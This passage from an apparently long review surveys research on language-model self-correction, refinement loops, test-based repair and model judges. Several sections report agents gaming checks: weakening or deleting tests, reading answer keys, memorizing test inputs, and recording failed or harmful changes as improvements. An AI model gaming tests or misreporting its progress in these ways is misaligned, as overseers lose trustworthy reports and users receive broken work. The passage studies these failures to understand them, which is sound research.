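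The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the translations. If error means points lost, this is the b in the equation. For most true scores they relied on BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference. A graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations by hand, with these results:

| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds |
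|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three models. The bias grew because the models gave higher scores to translations that were no better. GPT-3.5 already overrated its first drafts by almost 20 points out of 25, so its bias had little room to grow.

In one case, the Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Two rounds later, the translation still had four rats and the wrong medical history, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0, meaning a perfect translation. Its edits had mostly changed the phrasing, such as replacing "he added" with "he elaborated".

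Selection is a likely cause of this pattern. A fixed bias cannot explain it, because the gap between the measured and true error would then stay the same. Suppose that five drafts all deserve −10, and a model scores them −12, −9, −11, −7 and −11. The scores average −10, so the model is unbiased on average. But a loop that keeps only higher-scoring drafts ends up with the fourth, which the model overrates by 3 points. In each further round, the loop may replace that draft with one the model overrates even more.

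Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. They had three models each produce several independent translations and choose the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 20.9 when it chose from 32. Independent resampling therefore has the same weakness as refinement if the same model writes the candidates and chooses among them.

Style also contributes to the bias. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations from a different system, the bias of all three rose. The paraphrases were mostly worse than the originals, but the models scored them as improvements. Refinement did make the models' own translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure, so a reader who judged only the English might agree that the text was getting better.

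Accurate feedback reduced the bias. The researchers replaced the model's own review with InstructScore, a program that reports the location, type and severity of each error but does not correct it. All three models then improved their translations steadily, and the score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 to −1. The models could evidently fix their errors once they knew where the errors were. However, InstructScore had access to a reference translation, which nobody has when they need a text translated.

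Larger model size also helped. LLaMA2-70B's bias leveled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. This comparison covers one family of models and one language.

Later studies found related effects in other settings, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reviews several of them. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can recognize their own text, and that models better at recognizing it prefer it more strongly. In an essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues (2024), repeated refinement raised the scores a language model gave the essays while their real quality stagnated or fell.

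### The dispute over intrinsic self-correction

Early reports of successful self-correction led researchers to ask whether a model could improve its reasoning without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions from GSM8K and the multiple-choice dataset CommonSenseQA, then review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. They also repeated the method of some earlier studies, in which the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped once the answer was right.

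| Model and task | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Stopping with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

Accuracy rose with the answer key and fell without it. The gains with the key require very little skill. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two rounds. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved with the key.

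Huang and colleagues also objected that researchers often compared self-correction, which uses several responses, with a single response. On GSM8K, a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

The other criticism concerned the first prompt. Madaan and colleagues had reported a large gain from self-refinement on a task that involves writing a sentence containing a long list of given words. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, higher than any of the refined results, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

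*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* extended this criticism to the wider literature up to May 2024. It found no major study in which a model, prompted to review its own best first attempt, reliably improved its answers on general tasks. The survey separates three questions that earlier papers often confused: whether a model can improve its best attempt unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods that use similar amounts of computation. Testing a system that searches the web only while correcting does not answer the second question, because the system could have searched before its first answer.

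The survey also identified exceptions, tasks where self-correction can work because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. When a model is asked to list politicians born in New York, checking each name separately is easier than producing the list. In the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24, anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic. For most other tasks, the survey found that the bottleneck is producing reliable feedback, not acting on it.

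Other researchers blamed the instructions. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argued that a request to "find problems" implies that the answer is wrong. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems with this answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept the right answer when asked instead to verify whether that answer was the most appropriate one.

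Asking the models to find problems lowered average accuracy across six datasets from 89.1% to 80.5% for GPT-4 and from 73.8% to 62.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. With neutral wording and the sampling temperature set to zero, which minimizes randomness, all four models in the main experiment gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Higher temperatures hurt GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 usually reasoned before giving its verdict, while GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict first, so a random error there could affect everything that followed.

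The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. With the mildest of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried, GPT-4 Turbo ended half a point below its starting accuracy on both datasets, or one question out of 200. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, a gain of one question out of 1,221. Neutral wording prevents large losses, but in most of these tests it produced only small gains.

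Liu and colleagues did find one large gain, in Qwen2.5-14B, whose average accuracy over three datasets rose from 73.7% to 85.4%. But its first answers on GSM8K scored 74.5%, well below the 85.2% of the much smaller 3B version, so something other than mathematical ability had probably lowered its starting score. Even asking it to find problems in its answers raised its accuracy on GSM8K by almost 12 points.

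Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* that question-answering accuracy improved over several rounds of self-correction and then leveled off. When they repeatedly instructed models to give more moral responses, the models' uncertainty fell and then stabilized, and their performance also stabilized. Falling uncertainty is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since the measured error in a feedback loop with a biased sensor also falls toward zero, even though the actual error does not.

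In later experiments, Stav and colleagues told the critic to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and to report an error only if it could name a specific one. They also barred it from proposing a new answer. With these instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on the SAT problems but not on BBEH. This agrees with the 2024 survey's view that success depends mainly on how easy the answer is to check.

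### Broader tests of self-correction

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets of about 100 questions each. The table gives average accuracy over several models for methods that use no outside information. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. CoVe has the model check separate parts of its answer, and RCI has it criticize the answer and then improve it.

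| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no correction | 16.5% | 92.0% | 72.6% |
| RCI | 20.0% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| CoVe | 37.4% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | 40.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% |

Self-Refine more than doubled accuracy on GPQA, but this gain is hard to interpret because direct answers scored only 18.6%, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. Some of the improvement probably came from supplying a usable answer where the first response had none. On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning with no correction did about as well as the best correction methods. The gains of 4 to 7 points on MATH are more convincing, because the starting accuracy was reasonable and step-by-step reasoning did not produce them.

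Reflexion lost almost 19 points on GSM8K without its tools and gained 3 points with them. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers when they had only their own reflections to work from.

The benchmark also measured fixes and breaks separately, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise right and wrong answers from different models. With CoVe, Claude fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and broke 7.5% of the right ones. The net effect again depends on the starting accuracy. If each dataset's rates held for Claude's own answers, one round would add about 19 points on GPQA, where Claude started at 32% accuracy. It would add less than half a point on AQUA, a set of algebra problems, and on HotpotQA, where Claude started at 81% and 88%.

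Models trained to reason at length gained little in these tests. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues count among them, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most datasets while taking much longer to respond. The researchers argue that such models already check their work while producing the first answer, so a separate review mostly repeats that check.

*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why self-correction fails in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, using one simple task and three complex ones. On simple factual questions, asking models to reconsider made them waver in their final answers and in the intermediate stages of processing. The wording of the request could also bias the answer. On complex tasks, the failures resembled human cognitive biases. Repeating the original question after the request to reconsider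 reduced the problem, as did additional training on a few examples. The benefit of repeating the question suggests that some of the damage comes from the review prompt distracting the model from the question, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

### Missing an error and failing to fix it

A model can have a low correction rate because it misses its errors or because it fails to repair the ones it detects. Suppose one model detects 80% of its errors and repairs a quarter of those, while another detects only 25% and repairs 80% of those. If neither fixes an error it has not detected, both correct 20% of their errors. Their accuracy before and after a round may look the same, even though the first model needs better repairs and the second needs better error detection.

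*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested error detection and error correction separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. For each wrong solution, the researcher asked the model whether the solution was correct and, in a separate prompt, asked it to check and correct the solution. In another test, the model first named the step where it thought the error was and then used this as a hint.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognized as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with its own hint |
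|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 recognized most of its errors and corrected about a quarter of them. Claude recognized only 15 of its 148 errors but corrected 43, so it must have fixed at least 28 that it had not labeled as wrong. It could have done this by solving those problems again and getting different answers. A model can therefore correct a mistake without noticing it, a possibility that the simple calculation above leaves out.

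The paper calls the low correction rate of its most accurate model, DeepSeek, an "accuracy-correction paradox". The evidence for a paradox is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, of which it corrected 5. The 95% confidence interval for its true correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which overlaps with the intervals for the other two models. The paper also states that hints hurt every model, but in its own figures DeepSeek improved from 5 corrections to 8 with them. Hints did cut corrections by about half for GPT-3.5 and Claude, possibly because a wrong guess about where the error was kept them from reconsidering the rest of the solution.

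The experiment included no correct solutions, so the recognition rates are hard to interpret. A model that called every solution wrong would recognize 100% of its errors, even if it couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's 82% may reflect good judgment or a general tendency to find fault, and only testing it on correct solutions could show which.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied newer models on harder problems. In one test, they had models review each answer once and counted any change as a detection. Detection rates varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1 changed 10% of its answers on hard MATH problems and 22% on GPQA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, changed 1% and 5%. In the six combinations of model and task with enough changes to analyze, 65% to 89% of the new answers were wrong.

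The researchers conclude that models often detect an error and then replace it with another. They report that under 2% of all changes altered a right answer, but their other figures contradict this. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers, and 34% of the new answers were right, so the changes fixed about 7.4% of all answers. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so the review must have turned about 9.4% of all answers from right to wrong, which is more than 40% of the ones it changed. The researchers left unreadable answers out of their counts, which could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

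GPT-4.1's main problem on GPQA was therefore false alarms, not the fault named in the title. About 5% of all answers changed from one wrong answer to another, roughly half as many as changed from right to wrong. Getting better at repairing errors would not prevent false alarms. The definition of detection does not distinguish between these two faults, because an answer may change after the model notices a real error, suspects an error that isn't there, or solves the problem again. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate deliberate revision from random variation.

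Separating these faults requires recording, for every answer, right or wrong, at least the verdict before any revision and the result of the revision.

### When agents mistake stagnation for progress

A long-running agent judges its own work in every cycle, and its errors can accumulate in the product. In July 2026, Park and Choi tested this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. Simulated users determined the true result, and their chance of signing up depended on four features: whether the site had a clear button to click, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how much text there was. The agent could not see the simulation or its results directly.

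Each run used one of three evaluators to decide whether to keep each change. With self-evaluation, the program accepted any change that the agent made and justified. The second evaluator was a model judge, stronger than the agent, which read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject changes by default. The external evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Rejected changes were undone before the next cycle. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The site began with about 33 signups.

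| Evaluator | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External evaluator | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought none. In one self-evaluated run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear headline and button. The next three added customer testimonials and similar material, and signups fell to 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

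The sensor in the equation has a fixed bias, so its reading still falls when the true error falls, whereas the agent reported progress whatever happened. The design made this likely, because the agent was never asked to compare the old and new versions critically or given a real opportunity to reject a change. The result is a reason for caution about programs that accept an agent's report of success, but it doesn't measure how well the agent could judge its work if asked.

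The model judge is a better test of judgment, and it made mistakes in both directions. It approved a redesigned top section that lowered signups by 23, and it rejected two rewrites that would have raised them by 15 and 16. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design, but it had no way to find out how these particular users would respond.

A second task supports this explanation. Park and Choi gave the agent and the judge five visible requirements, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge then accepted no unproductive changes, while half of those accepted under self-evaluation were still unproductive. A capable model can apparently judge the work when it has the evidence, but not when success depends on something it cannot see.

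Two other studies that Park and Choi discuss suggest the same boundary but don't establish it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found a model judge highly effective at catching agents that cheated on coding tasks, where the cheating was visible in the code. Advani (2026) found that no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected when agents declared success after failing, even though the tasks had definite right outcomes.

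The website experiment was too small for precise conclusions. With three runs per evaluator, the share of accepted changes that brought no gain ranged from 50% to 67% under self-evaluation and from 33% to 67% under the judge, so the ranges overlap. The external evaluator scored zero by definition, since it used the same simulation that determined the true result. Park and Choi also changed their main measure after registering it. The original measure counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators scored zero on it because every accepted change that brought no gain had done harm. The new measure is more sensible, but the switch makes the result exploratory.

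Another variation suggests that the decision to keep or discard a change mattered more than the detail of the feedback. When the agent received only the external evaluator's decision on each change, without the number of signups, the runs ended with an average of 110 signups instead of 113.

Park and Choi began the study after watching a real agent run a web service for six weeks. The agent's own review accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent detected the stagnation, but its rules rewarded new analysis, so analyzing the stagnation counted as progress. After the operators added an external check on real results, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing changes in the next few cycles, though a single case cannot establish that the check caused the shift.

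An external measurement can also be biased. In one cycle, the agent removed the email verification step for new users, and signups in the simulation rose by 7, which counted as a success. The model judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts, which is a reasonable objection for a real business.

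## Outside checks that guide or mislead repair

An outside check adds information that the model's own judgment lacks. If a model proposes 1+1+4+6 as a way to make 24, a calculator returns 12. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers also give results that don't depend on the model's judgment. A second model that only reads the answer may add much less, because it can make the same mistakes as the first.

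A checker can accept wrong work (a false acceptance), which a sound checker never does, or reject correct work (a false rejection). In a loop that stops when the check passes, false acceptances are usually worse because they end the loop with a wrong answer. A false rejection triggers another round, in which the reviser may spoil a right answer.

### Sound checks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: the Game of 24, graph coloring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph coloring requires coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unfamiliar words. In every domain, a simple program could check a proposed solution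 without error.

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier attempts. The researchers tested three levels of feedback from the program: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. They also sampled new answers independently until the program accepted one.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
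| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound check, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound check, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound check, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Sound check, 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Sound check, 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

When GPT-4 checked its own graph colorings, most of the harm came from rejecting correct ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. A loop with such a checker discards correct answers and ends on a later, worse one when it runs out of rounds.

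Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and little from the feedback. Three of the four domains support this, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 fresh attempts achieved. This may be because the first invalid step in a plan shows where to start the repair, while a clash between two colors gives little information about how to recolor the rest of the network. Fresh attempts still have the advantage of short prompts, whereas the prompts in a feedback loop grow with every failure.

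Recent searches for new mathematics also combine many proposals with a strict evaluator. In *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote programs that construct quantum error-correcting codes. The project closed nine gaps in published tables of such codes, partly by finding better codes and partly by proving that others cannot exist. Researchers then worked with Claude Fable 5 to turn the discoveries into a general theorem, and the proof checker Lean confirmed its algebraic core. Here too, feedback between rounds did not always help, and in ten paired runs its usefulness depended on the research proposal the model received at the start.

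A sound check can also keep errors out of a loop without leading to any improvement. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a search in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve a proved bound on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis. Of the 103 programs it produced, 88 passed the check but only matched the starting bound, and the other 15 failed. The model kept resubmitting the original proof with cosmetic edits.

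The researchers in that project also compared the Lean statement with the original, byte for byte, after every set of runs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement is still the one they wanted to prove.

### Tests that leave things out

Most software has no sound check of correctness, because test suites cover only some of the required behavior. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test did both in the same query.

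Almost every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search strategy used with it. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs in place of a compiler.

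Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. That label is too broad because an agent that builds every feature in good faith but fails to connect them leaves the same kind of gap as one that memorizes the tests.

Tests written to reproduce a particular bug can be incomplete. Such a test usually counts as good if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) found that, among tests that met this standard, only the more rigorous ones led to better repairs. Making the tests stricter while revising the fixes helped at first, but the number of solved bugs stopped rising after the third round.

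### Checks that the loop can change

An agent can make a failing test pass by repairing the program or by weakening the test. Weakening the test is a particular risk when the agent's job is to write it. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, Yu and Yuan, 2026) studied ChatAssert, a system that completes Java tests whose final assertion, the line that states what result the program should give, is missing. ChatAssert runs the model's assertion, reports any failure and asks for a correction. The current program counts as correct in this task, so a failure means that the assertion is wrong.

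In one example, a test added a connection to a pool, and the model asserted that the pool called "default" contained exactly one connection. The assertion failed because the pool had another name. The model then asserted that "default" contained more than zero connections, which also failed. Its third version asserted only that the object managing the connections existed. This passed, but it would also pass if the program miscounted connections. The right repair was to correct the pool's name in the assertion and still require exactly one connection.

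The researchers tested 500 missing assertions from 38 projects. They measured an assertion's strength by making small, deliberate changes to the program and comparing how many the test detected with how many the original human-written test detected.

| Measure | Qwen3-Coder-30B, one attempt | Qwen3-Coder-30B, with repair | GPT-5-mini, one attempt | GPT-5-mini, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions that pass | 55.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |
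| Faults detected on problems that all methods passed | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| Faults detected when failed assertions count as zero | 50.8% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

The drop of about 5 points in the second row understates how much repair weakened the tests. An assertion that is always true still scored about 40%, because many faults crash the test before it reaches the assertion. Measured from that level, repair removed about a tenth of what the assertions contributed. But the last row shows that repair increased the total number of faults detected, because more of the tests ran successfully. Compared with a single attempt from a short prompt, the loop produced more usable tests, but they were somewhat weaker on average.

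Li and colleagues got better results without a loop. Their system gives the model an outline of the surrounding code, lets it request values from the running program, and then prompts it for one assertion. Pass rates rose to 80.8% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 88.2% for GPT-5-mini, and fault detection was slightly higher than for the one-attempt assertions. The extra information showed the model the right value, which a bare failure report often did not.

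A repair loop can reach a passing result by removing the test. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repaired automated tests in ten families of scenarios, three of which never converged. One persistent failure disappeared at the seventh retry only because the test case no longer existed. Another sequence produced 113 consecutive reports, each after the maximum of 16 retries, but no test that could run.

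Repair can avoid weakening tests when the corrected value comes from an independent source. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) replaced wrong expected values in tests with the output of a reference solution. None of the 34 test suites that already passed got worse, and they caught wrong programs as well as before. However, the method needs a correct program, which is often what the agent has to write. Without one, a separate review can still look for weaker assertions. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for this, and a researcher inspected a sample without seeing the model's verdicts.

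Tests can also mislead a loop even when no assertion is weakened. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models write test inputs for programming-contest problems. One accepted solution supplied the expected outputs, and a test scored well if it exposed real faulty submissions. The researchers then generated more candidates by automatically altering the inputs, and kept the best.

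On the main set of 114 problems, this search seemed to improve fault detection by about 12 percentage points for both models. When the researchers removed the chosen tests on which other accepted solutions disagreed, the improvement shrank to about 2 points. Two software engineering students judged 94% of the rejected inputs invalid. If a problem promises positive numbers, for example, correct programs may behave differently on a test containing zero, so a faulty program's disagreement with the reference solution on that test doesn't reveal its actual fault. After the removal, independent resampling with the same number of candidates beat the altered inputs by 6 to 19 points across all the conditions.

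Liang and colleagues also used a placebo to test whether feedback itself helped. In a three-round loop, one group of prompts listed the faults each earlier input had exposed. Another group had the same format and similar totals, but with the faults matched to inputs at random.

| Change in fault detection against independent resampling | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | −6.1 points | +2.7 points |
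| Placebo feedback | −6.2 points | +3.2 points |

Most of the change in the second column evidently came from the loop's format or the rough progress totals, which the placebo version also contained. Without the placebo, the change would look like evidence that the newer model learned from its results. A follow-up on other problems did not settle whether the detailed feedback had a small benefit.

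Agents can also bypass a check they are not supposed to touch. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found and read the answer key. Their reported scores were 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%. Stronger protection can work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents attempted shortcuts on 15 of 20 very long software tasks, but no shortcut earned credit. However, a changed test file does not prove that an agent cheated. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gemini deleted the test file six times, always after writing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up.

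### Judges that read the agent's own account

A model judge often receives the agent's log as well as its work. The log can help explain where a long task went wrong, but the judge may also rely on it instead of examining the work itself. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tested this with short generated videos in which a person was supposed to do two things, such as pick up a mug and then drink from it. In the failed clips, the second action was missing.

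Xu simulated a repair loop that started from 36 failed clips and allowed up to four rounds. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, saw frames from the clip and a log containing the plan and a message that the video tool had run successfully, which meant only that the tool had returned a file. The judge still accepted 72% of the failed clips before any repair.

| Judge | What it saw | Clips the judge passed | Clips that were truly correct |
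|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 94% | 92% |

The agent in this simulation acted honestly. Whenever the judge rejected a clip, the agent generated a new one, although it could have chosen cheaper actions that changed only the text. The loop failed because the judge rarely rejected the clips that needed replacing. When the judge saw only frames, the loop did replace those clips, which tripled the cost per task.

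Telling the judge to ignore the text was less effective than removing it. In a larger set of clips, a log that falsely reported success raised the false acceptance rates of three judges with downloadable weights from 7–19% to 78–90%. Telling them to use only the frames still left the rates at 41–63%. Xu recommends giving the judge only the evidence that can settle each requirement: frames for what happens in the video, and the log for questions such as whether the agent wrote a plan first. Judges that saw only the log answered such questions about as well as those that saw everything.

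*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents. When the researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning to overstate its progress, without changing what it did, the judges accepted more failures. Warnings and detailed scoring guides only partly solved the problem.

### Why more rounds favor passing the check

When a loop repeats until a judge accepts the output, each round gives wrong work another chance to pass. The returned output is selected for passing, so it is not typical of what the loop produces. If the reviser also receives the judge's comments, its edits can move toward whatever the judge rewards, and neither effect requires any intention to deceive.

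*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the essay-editing experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model's scores rose without a matching improvement in quality. The same model revised and scored 23 college application essays over five rounds, and people with a background in the humanities also scored them without knowing their history. With GPT-3.5, both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but only the model's kept rising for depth, detail and style.

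A second copy of the judge, which saw only the current essay, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came mainly from the shared conversation rather than a general inability to score essays. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human readers rated its later essays higher.

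The same problem has appeared in newer systems. One of the loops in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* revised the prompt of an agent that finds and explains defects. The judge favored certain technical terms, and the revised prompt made the agent wrap every explanation in them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that this raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Because the change was in a reusable prompt, it affected every later task as well.

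Wahi also points out that a judge's error does not always mislead selection. If a judge scores every draft 2 points too high, the best draft still comes first. Errors mislead selection when they vary between drafts, as in the earlier translation experiments. A constant error can still make a loop stop too early, as the biased word counter did.

In *SpecBench*, longer searches by current coding agents did not close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and the most severe gaps often widened. For Claude Code and Codex, the typical gap was larger late in the search. No search strategy consistently kept the gap smaller. Keeping the version with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap but worked relatively well for another coding agent, OpenCode.

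Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a stronger form of the effect, in which the judge's verdicts change the model itself. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K math problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and then trained on the ones it preferred. After two iterations, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key, the judge's acceptance rate did not rise in this way and accuracy improved by 3 points.

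Training differs from revising a draft, so we can't use these numbers to predict the effect of a few rounds of repair. But Zhou found the same pattern in code and competition mathematics without training, by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge ranked highest.

### The ceiling set by false acceptance

False acceptances limit what a loop can achieve even if the reviser never learns to exploit the checker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.30 probability of being correct, the checker accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, and the loop stops at the first acceptance. In each round, 30% of attempts are correct and accepted, 7% are wrong and accepted, and 63% are wrong and rejected, which sends the loop to another round.

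| Rounds allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.0% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 48.9% | 11.4% | 39.7% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 18.7% | 1.0% |
| No limit | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |

With p for the probability that an attempt is right and f for the false acceptance rate, the limit is

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

More rounds bring the loop closer to 81.1% but never past it. Reducing f from 10% to 1% raises the limit to 97.7%. False rejections lower the limit when f is above zero. If the checker with f at 10% also rejected half of the right attempts, the loop would have more chances to accept a wrong one, and the limit would fall to 68.2%.

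Differences in difficulty between tasks lower the average limit. Suppose attempts still succeed 30% of the time on average, but 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% on the other half. The limit is 92% on the easier tasks and 34% on the harder ones, for an average of 63%. As with mixed difficulty in the two-rate model, the easier tasks finish first, so later acceptances are less likely to be right.

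In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked model-written programs with the limited tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the HumanEval tests but failed the HumanEval+ tests. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

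Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program, and the best number of attempts was then often below 10, even when computation was free. The harder tasks in the example show why, since only 34% of their accepted answers are right. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the gain from a right one, continuing to search for an answer that passes loses value on average.

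A checker also limits repair when it accepts failed drafts at the start, because those drafts never reach the reviser. The 8B video judge accepted 72% of the failed clips immediately, so no repair method could have corrected more than 28% of them.

These calculations hold the false acceptance rate fixed. In Zhou's experiment, that rate rose from 65% to 91% as the model trained on the judge's verdicts. When a loop makes errors more convincing in this way, the ceiling falls as the loop runs.

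### Would a stronger judge solve this?

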